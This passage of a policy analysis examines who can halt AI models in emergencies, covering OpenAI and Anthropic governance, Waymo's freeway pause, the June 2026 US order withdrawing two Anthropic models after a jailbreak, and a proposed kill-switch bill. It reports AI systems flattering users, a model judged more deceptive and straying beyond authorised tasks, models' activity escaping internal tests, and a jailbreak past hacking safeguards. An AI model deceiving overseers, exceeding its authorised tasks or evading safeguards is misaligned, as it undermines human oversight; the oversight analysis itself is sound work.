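| Who approves a release? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, usually on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| Who can halt one? | The company is free to pause at any time, but the policy names nobody to do it in an emergency | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can also order a change of course |
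| Who can make an exception? | No separate procedure; the officer interprets the policy | The chief executive or a delegate can accept the remaining risk |
| Who hears about it? | The board and the Trust promptly; at least 200 employees see the full Risk Report | A board committee can see the process and demand reports; employees can ask for a summary |
| Is there a published emergency procedure? | Not in the policy | In outline only |

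Both companies rely heavily on the chief executive. OpenAI's arrangement is probably quicker in an emergency because one person can decide alone. That helps if the person wants to halt a model, but it also lets them grant a waiver just as quickly when they should refuse it.

It is less clear who has this authority in Europe. OpenAI's Irish company is legally the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, and its directors oversee the models' risks there. OpenAI doesn't say whether those directors could halt a model in Europe that the American leadership wanted to keep running.

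### What happens in an emergency

Anthropic wrote its policy for decisions that take weeks. If the company finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly more risk than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Outside reviewers of a Risk Report get 30 days to comment. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development in any circumstances it considers appropriate, but did not specify whether the engineer on duty may order a pause.

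OpenAI has a fast track for quickly developing risks of severe harm. The company can ask the Safety Advisory Group to deal with such a risk urgently, and the group's chair should work with leadership on an immediate response. But OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The hypothetical attack on hospital records would be a disaster for the hospitals but would fall far below that threshold.

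OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan for lesser emergencies. Under the plan, which OpenAI summarises in about a page, staff assess a report, determine how severe the incident is, notify the right teams, contain the problem and look for the cause. The summary doesn't specify who may shut down a service or how soon they must decide.

Customers would gain a lot from knowing that someone can switch off a model, and disclosing that person's job title would do little to help an attacker. There are good reasons to keep other parts of such a plan private, such as the exact thresholds.

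Companies also need to practice their emergency plans. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it gave safety drills a lower priority and put more effort into continuously attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses. Those attacks are valuable, but they don't test how staff would respond. A drill would show whether someone with access to the controls can be reached in the middle of the night.

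Exceptions get even less attention than halts. Anthropic lets some vetted users work without the classifiers that apply to everyone else. In plans from 2024, it said it would check whether the user was trustworthy and whether the work was beneficial. This arrangement is closer to a central bank's standing facility than to an emergency loan, so the hypothetical hospital would have had to apply before the attack.

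The policy allows temporary departures. Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards as the latest Risk Report describes them or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. It also says it should try hard to ensure that ongoing changes, "as opposed to temporary" ones, don't significantly increase risk. If the company lifted a classifier for the hospital for one afternoon, the public might first read about it months later, and only if Anthropic thought it noteworthy. By contrast, the operator of an American nuclear plant must tell its regulator within an hour when the plant departs from its technical specifications.

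A lighter standard for temporary changes makes some sense, since a brief exception exposes the public to less risk than a permanent one. But a dangerous answer can cause harm within a minute. A better rule would require a short report to the board within a day of any exception that involves the most serious risks, even if the public has to wait longer.

### Lowering safeguards because a competitor has

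Competitor clauses let a company change its safeguards in response to what other companies do. Suppose OpenAI's model refuses detailed questions about growing a dangerous virus, and a competitor then releases an equally capable model that answers them. The reasoning is that anyone who wants the answers can now use the competitor's model, so OpenAI's refusals mostly inconvenience honest biologists.

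OpenAI sets several conditions for lowering its own safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that another developer has a system with dangerous capabilities and hasn't put comparable safeguards in place. It must judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and publish enough information to support that claim.

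The last condition does little to restrain OpenAI if the other developer has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. Most of the restraint then has to come from the condition on overall risk, which is hard to apply. Five companies could each honestly judge their own contribution to the risk too small to matter, even if the five contributions together were large. The clause also has no expiry date, so it would not require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the careless competitor improved six months later.

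Anthropic's version mostly sets out when the company must be more careful. It applies to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, meaning models that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or have helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches or exceeds their safeguards.

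Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a competitor that takes few precautions. Anthropic may then go ahead by arguing that its model adds little to the risk other companies' models already create. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic requires the board and the Trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report, whereas they normally hear about it afterwards. It must also describe what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to press for regulation.

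That extra approval is the best feature of either clause. Executives under commercial pressure would like to believe an argument about competitors, so people outside management should test it. Such pressure is likely at both companies, which Fortune reported were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars.

Anthropic considers competitors because a careful company that stops alone may let careless ones set the pace. It also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation hadn't yet arisen. It had previously committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI recounts, but it dropped that promise in the February 2026 rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy.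 Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might abandon key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

The worry about careless competitors is reasonable, but it has little to do with emergencies. Nobody can rigorously confirm in an afternoon what a competitor's model can do and how well its safeguards work. A competitor's release may justify changing the ordinary rules after proper review, but it shouldn't trigger an override or allow an incident commander to lower a safeguard.

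### Three decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI has had to stop or withhold a model at three stages: after millions of people were using it, during internal testing, and shortly before release.

In April 2025, a version of GPT-4o was already in ChatGPT when its behaviour with users showed that it was too flattering. Within about a day, staff had changed its instructions and begun restoring the old version, but OpenAI's account doesn't name the person who ordered either step.

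OpenAI's framework played little part. The current version, published on 15 April, tracks three kinds of danger, none of which covers flattery: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The staff who withdrew the update were using whatever authority they had to fix a faulty product. Many future emergencies will probably also fall outside the framework, so if a company grants emergency powers only under its framework, often nobody will have the authority to act.

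Changing the instructions first was a good decision. The change was quick to make and easy to undo, and it reduced the harm while staff prepared the slower, more complete remedy.

The second case began in internal tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July 2026 led staff to unusual activity by the company's own models, and staff began stopping the tests that day. On 20 July they connected the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed its involvement.

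OpenAI then stopped a wider set of research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with access to the internet, and reviewed each piece of work to decide what could safely restart. It also deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and regularly briefed the board's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. As far as OpenAI has described it, the committee's role was to be kept informed while management acted. This arrangement is probably right for the first few days, when a committee would only slow the response.

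Disclosure came two days after the alert, which is fast, but an internal team had seen warning signs in late May, more than seven weeks before the alert. OpenAI admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated such signs had contributed to the incident. Its remedy includes clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These are very basic questions to be clarifying after an incident of this size, although most of OpenAI's competitors may not have answered them publicly either.

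By November OpenAI could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying, and people then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A dangerous run could therefore continue for an hour before anyone used the 35-second switch. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically, which seems sensible for internal tests, where no customer loses service.

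In response, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called this the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety. Experts estimate that the computing power for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

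Another reason for the pause was that OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, might have reached Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company paused much of its work on Astra but continued some training and testing under stricter controls. It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

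Whether that counts as the halt the framework promised depends on when OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, which OpenAI's own leadership decides. The company could reasonably argue that it needed to run the model to find out how dangerous it was. But a rule doesn't restrain people much when they write, interpret and apply it themselves. The government wasn't in a position to check, either. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay voluntarily.

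The third and most straightforward decision came in late September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

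Jain explained the decision publicly, but under the framework the chief executive or a delegate had the final say. The consequence was a missed launch. Nobody had to act within minutes, and no ambulance service depended on the unreleased model.

In 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o although some expert testers felt uneasy about it. In 2026 it withheld a different model because of its test results, which is an encouraging change. However, a company that can refuse to launch a model may not be able to withdraw one quickly after launch, because customers will have built their work around it.

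The people who might object to a deployment may also leave the company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and several other senior people who had worked on safety or ethics had left OpenAI. People leave for many reasons, and Jain's role in September suggests that the function survived. But if emergency authority depends on one respected person, the company may lose it when that person leaves. The authority should belong to a post, with a trained deputy who can take over the same day.

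### What a deployer can stop

A deployer can usually stop using a model whenever it likes, but it is harder to ensure that somebody notices the need, has permission to act and can stop the model without causing more harm.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse their output. Those people must also be able to interrupt a system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to suspend a risky system, and to inform the provider immediately after a serious incident.

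These duties, now postponed to at least December 2027, cover only some uses of AI. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that dispatch emergency services, so the hypothetical ambulance service's planner would probably count, at least if it decides which crew goes where. A shop's customer service chatbot generally wouldn't count as high-risk.

The word "authority" in Article 26 may matter more than the button. A dispatcher who needs a manager's permission to stop the planner doesn't have much authority over it. The ambulance service could settle this with a one-sentence rule that any dispatch supervisor may stop the planner at any time and must then phone the duty manager.

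Neither article gives a deployer a way to loosen the developer's safeguards. The hospital may have excellent reasons for wanting the classifier lifted, but it can't lift it alone because the classifier runs on the developer's systems. A deployer running an open-weight model on its own machines can remove safeguards without asking anyone. It also becomes responsible for switching the model off if something goes wrong, because no outside company can. If it substantially modifies a high-risk system, the Act treats it as the provider, with a provider's duties.

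Many deployers don't deal with the developer directly. Suppose the ambulance service buys its planner from a software firm, which accesses the model through a cloud host. The software firm, the host and the developer can each cut the service off, perhaps without knowing that ambulances depend on it. Normally, only the developer can relax the model's safeguards. The ambulance service's request would have to go through the software firm and the host first, and might not reach the developer before the end of the shift.

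Contracts can shorten that chain. They should give the ambulance service a phone number at the developer or the host, as well as at the software firm. They should require each of these companies to give as much warning as possible before cutting off the service, and to explain how it will restart. They should also let the ambulance service stop using the planner without a financial penalty if it suspects a fault. A small customer won't get such terms from a large developer just by asking, so the software firm may have to negotiate them for all its customers.

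The supplier will want its own right to suspend an account, and its incident commander needs that right. The contract should limit suspensions to the affected account or function where possible, and identify safety-critical customers in advance.

### Something to switch to

The right to stop an AI system is of little use to an organisation that can't work without it. The ambulance service needs a fallback, and which one it chooses depends on the kind of failure it is preparing for.

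An older model from the same developer is easy to switch to and will probably behave in a familiar way. It helps if the new model has a fault, but not if the developer suspends the customer's account or takes everything offline. A model from another developer would still work in those cases, unless both models run in the same data centre and the host is having trouble. An open-weight model on the ambulance service's own computers is the most independent option, as Hugging Face's responders found, but somebody has to maintain it. If all of these fail, the service can still use maps and radios.

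The fallback has to work for as long as it is needed. Dispatchers may be able to plan routes by hand for an hour on a quiet Tuesday but not for a whole Saturday night. The ambulance service should test manual planning during a busy shift, with the planner still running in the background in case the test goes badly. It should repeat the test at least once a year, because the dispatchers who remember how to plan by hand will gradually retire.

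A fallback also makes it easier to stop an AI system in time. If switching to the fallback causes ten minutes of inconvenience rather than chaos, a supervisor can act on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof.

### Waymo's freeway pause

In November 2026, a regulator and an operator stopped parts of the same driverless taxi service within days of each other. Several Waymo cars had entered a section of freeway closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo, which operates in several American cities, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026).

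California didn't need Waymo's agreement, and it could act on what the cars had done without first finding the fault in their software. But its order applied only in California, so its officials had no power to keep Waymo's cars off freeways in other states, even if the same fault could affect them. Waymo had that power, and it also knew where its cars were and which software they were running.

On the other hand, Waymo's nationwide pause came after the state's order. The company had paused freeway rides before, so it clearly had the means. Perhaps it was already considering another pause, but an operator that earns money from every ride has a reason to wait for more evidence. An operator's ability to pause service across states doesn't help much if it needs a regulator to prompt it.

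They would also have different powers over the restart. Waymo could presumably resume freeway rides in other states once it was satisfied with its own fix, while in California it would have to satisfy the state as well. The state's review is valuable because otherwise the company that wants to restart would alone decide whether restarting is safe.

Neither of them stopped more than they needed to. On 18 November Waymo's cars were still working on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo said the freeway incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. If that is roughly right, stopping everything might have done harm, because some passengers who had to find another ride would probably have been less safe. That was a good reason to keep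 the city service running. But the average doesn't show that the cars could handle a closed freeway, so it was a poor reason to leave them on the freeway.

An AI developer is in a similar position to Waymo but has customers in many more places. If one country ordered it to switch off a faulty function, only the developer could switch that function off everywhere else the same day.

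## What happened when the US government had two AI models withdrawn in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two AI models from foreign nationals. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide, including Americans, within five hours. This was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

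### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers blocked most requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models to find and fix flaws in important software.

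Anthropic had notified government officials of the release several times in advance and they hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Commerce Department had also tested Fable and found no significant concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic didn't need the government's permission to release it. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to let officials test new models before release, but it was voluntary.

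Within days, researchers at Amazon found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power, promptly told Anthropic.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from other companies. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

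The warning reached the cabinet quickly because Amazon's chief executive was already talking to the White House. An independent researcher with the same finding would probably have waited much longer to be heard.

On Friday officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. Shortly after 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to do it, citing a threat to national security. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. the company had taken both models offline.

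### How an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone outside the United States, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement applied "until further notice", with criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick didn't explain why the requirement was necessary.

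US export law covers some foreigners inside the country because it treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country, known as a *deemed export*. A Canadian on a work visa in Ohio would need a licence, just as one in Toronto would. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting everyone off. The order also covered its own foreign employees, some of whom it might have needed to fix the flaw.

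European politicians called the order a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that this is probably wrong. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for all users, and they had no obvious legal power to stop Americans from using an American model. Export control was the strongest tool they could use immediately, and it happens to restrict access by nationality.

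That explanation is convincing, but it means the shutdown depended on a gap in Anthropic's records. If the company had been checking passports, American users, including criminals, could have kept using the models. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. A second order of this kind might therefore have a quite different effect.

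The order also cut off organisations trying to make AI safer. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while testing them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Fable had been on sale for only three days, and the damage would probably have been worse if it had been on sale for longer. Customers could also still use Anthropic's other models.

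### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side in a post the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards that separated Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, but he refused. Sacks thought this hypocritical, because Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He wrote that the government had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

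In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the jailbreak had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a jailbreak like this justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models.

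The technical evidence mostly supports Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she judged that Amazon's paper described ordinary defensive work. Several officials told reporters that a document from Amazon was misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same worrying capabilities.

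Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic obviously wanted that result, but the officials' doubts also support it.

The government has a better case about how Anthropic behaved. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company's initial position was that this was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter. The sides also disagree about how much warning there was. Officials described hours of pleading, while a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that there was no sign before the ultimatum that the government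 saw Fable as a threat.

Anthropic could perhaps have offered a crude temporary block while it argued about how serious the flaw was. It had already accepted many false alarms in biology for safety. When a major partner reports a flaw in the safeguards on a company's most dangerous model, the company should probably restrict the affected function first and lift the restriction if the report proves wrong. But officials made that harder by giving Anthropic a 90-minute deadline and no details.

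The two sides also distrusted each other before Jassy called. A few weeks earlier, officials had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign telecoms company they suspected of ties to China had access to Mythos. Anthropic cut the company off.

Anthropic had also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a judge in California had ruled the label unlawful retaliation. A divided appeals court in Washington later sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

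Sacks said the June order had nothing to do with these disputes. But the day after the models went offline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Hegseth's comment doesn't show that Lutnick acted out of revenge, but it does show why Lutnick should have given reasons for the order. Without them, nobody outside the government could tell whether he was responding to the flaw or to the disputes.

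### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington, and after two weeks of talks Lutnick relaxed the order. His letter of 26 June let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Mythos 5 returned before Fable, although it had fewer safeguards. The government had approved each of its users, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable.

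The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this, arguing that Anthropic couldn't block the behaviour without making the model less useful to defenders.

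Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department withdrew a model whose original safeguards its own specialists rated highly.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about significant jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. It also began setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and started work with other companies on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The promises are mostly useful, but Anthropic made them under pressure. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a government that could switch off its best products. Lutnick had reserved the right in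 the 26 June letter to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

### Is using a model from abroad an export?

Lutnick used an *"is informed" letter*, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. The department has often used these letters to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

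The department can require a licence only for something that counts as an export. Sending a model's *weights* abroad would fairly clearly count, because the weights are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power could run it. But people who use Fable send requests to Anthropic's computers and get answers back, without ever receiving the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the order is hard to fit into the existing rules. A company makes a deemed export to a foreigner inside the United States only if it "releases" technology to that person. The department has said that potential access isn't enough, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*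 (2026) points out that the House thought the bill necessary because the controls hadn't traditionally covered foreigners who use American software online.

The government could reply that access can leak the technology itself through *distillation*, in which a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. But Harvard Law Review notes that a skilled programmer can also partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, and the deemed-export rule still excludes that version.

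One could also argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, such as instructions for building an attack tool. This argument is more promising, since Anthropic clearly does release its model's answers to users. But it would support controls on dangerous answers better than a licence requirement for the whole model, which also does harmless work.

The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter itself applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

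Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order. Legion is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, and it has developers in Canada who lost access to the models. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the urgency, so the case may end without a ruling on whether remote use is an export.

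The threat remains useful to the government. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools" at its disposal if they don't follow the voluntary testing process (S&P Global, 2026).

### Judging the order on the five questions

Lutnick had no revenue from Fable to protect, and he acted quickly, sending the letter about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. The problem is that one department could do this alone. Kessler confirmed that the order had no interagency review and argued that it didn't need one. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, normally needs five board members and the Treasury Secretary to agree before it opens an emergency lending programme.

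The government had not published the conditions that would trigger such an order, and officials gave several explanations for its purpose. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak. Another official thought the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). A third explanation was a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The emergency would end at a different time under each explanation, so Anthropic couldn't be sure what it had to do. Kessler later told Congress that the department had acted on its evaluation of the risks and that the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

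The order went much too far. It locked out allied hospitals and banks that wanted to repair their software, but didn't bar American criminals from using the model. If the jailbreak was the reason for the order, it isn't obvious why the department included Mythos 5, since Mythos users already had fewer safeguards and gained little from a way around Fable's. The department could have started by restricting Fable's ability to analyse code and let vetted users keep Mythos, unless it had evidence against one of them. It did at least leave Anthropic's older models available.

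The order had no expiry date. If Lutnick had needed to give written reasons to renew it after a week, he would have had to decide by 19 June which of the explanations he meant. He handled the relaxation of the order better, restoring access first to government-approved organisations and then to everyone else.

Nobody independent reviewed the decision while it was in force. The department that imposed the controls also tested the new safeguards and decided when to lift the order. On 18 June, two House members from each party sent Lutnick twelve questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access. They requested answers by 26 June, but Kessler's hearing took place in July, after the models were back.

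### Did the government need to be so quick and secretive?

Officials had reasons to move fast and keep quiet. If the flaw had been as grave as Sacks believed, a public warning would have prompted attackers to use Fable before access ended. Publishing the method would have taught it to more people. Waiting was also risky because nobody can take back attack code. Christakis adds that European authorities would also have come under pressure to act on a credible warning like Amazon's.

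None of that justified keeping the details from Anthropic, which had to fix the flaw. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence from the government and had to work out for itself which report prompted the order. Officials could also have briefed members of Congress in private, and the four representatives offered to hold a classified meeting.

The need for speed doesn't explain the lack of reasons either. Officials had spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. They had time to write a page explaining the problem and how to fix it. Even if they hadn't had time before the withdrawal, they could have sent it to Anthropic on Monday, when the models were already offline.

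## What emergency powers over AI should governments have?

The US government used an export law to force two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 because it had no law designed for that purpose. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed one. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

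### Who the bill covers

The bill applies to a company that offers a powerful AI system to others, for example through a website or a programming interface. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, and must have earned the company at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

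Both thresholds could miss dangerous models. Computing gets cheaper, so a model that costs $100 million to develop today might cost $40 million in a few years and be just as capable. The stock exchanges had the opposite problem in the 1990s, when rising share prices made their fixed triggers too sensitive. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update the bill's definitions every year, which should help.

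The revenue test is harder to apply because Fable 5, one of the two Anthropic models, went on sale in June 2026 and so earned nothing in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, the government would have no power over a new model until the following January. If it applies to all of a company's large models together, the bill would probably cover Anthropic's new models from their first day. The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, but DHS should settle the question in its rules. Under either reading, the bill would not cover a start-up's first model, even if it were powerful.

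Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off all its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring *graduated measures*, a range of responses from the mildest restriction to full shutdown, but it could decide not to require them. The bill's examples of these measures include slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities and moving customers to an earlier version. They are similar to the options in the 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, and the bill uses the same term, "deployment corrections".

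### What counts as an incident

The government could issue an order only after a "covered incident", and the bill recognises four kinds:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
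- The system escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The bill's definition of lost control is very broad. It could cover the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users in April 2025, which was arguably pursuing their approval, a goal OpenAI hadn't intended. The bill gives more serious examples, such as a model that obtains its own weights without permission, but doesn't limit the definition to them. A Secretary who wanted to shut down a chatbot that was merely annoying could probably find an incident that qualifies.

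The bill is also too narrow, because the incident must already have occurred. Suppose DHS learns that a model will explain to anyone who asks how to disable a common insulin pump. Nobody has used the instructions yet, so nobody has died, and the model hasn't resisted a shutdown or hidden anything. DHS might argue that the model is out of control, but otherwise it would have to wait for an incident.

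The bill requires an incident before the government can issue orders. It mentions credible risk only in the part about what companies must be able to do. Even some of the bill's supporters describe it as if this gap didn't exist. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praises it for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

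Requiring an incident before officials can use emergency powers stops them from shutting down a model over a rumour. But some harm can't be undone, so it would make sense to allow at least a narrow restriction when there is strong evidence of danger.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is mostly sensible, because developers need to provoke bad behaviour in tests and would test less if every bad result could lead to a shutdown order.

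However, the exclusion may rule out the two events that Lieu's office gives as reasons for the bill. One is the break-in at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it began inside an OpenAI test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the models got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied. The other event is the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards by testing it, and there was no sign that anyone had been hurt.

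The bill would also leave the export law unchanged. If officials couldn't prove that an incident had occurred, they could go back to the method they used in June, which has fewer limits.

### From the order to the courtroom

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement.

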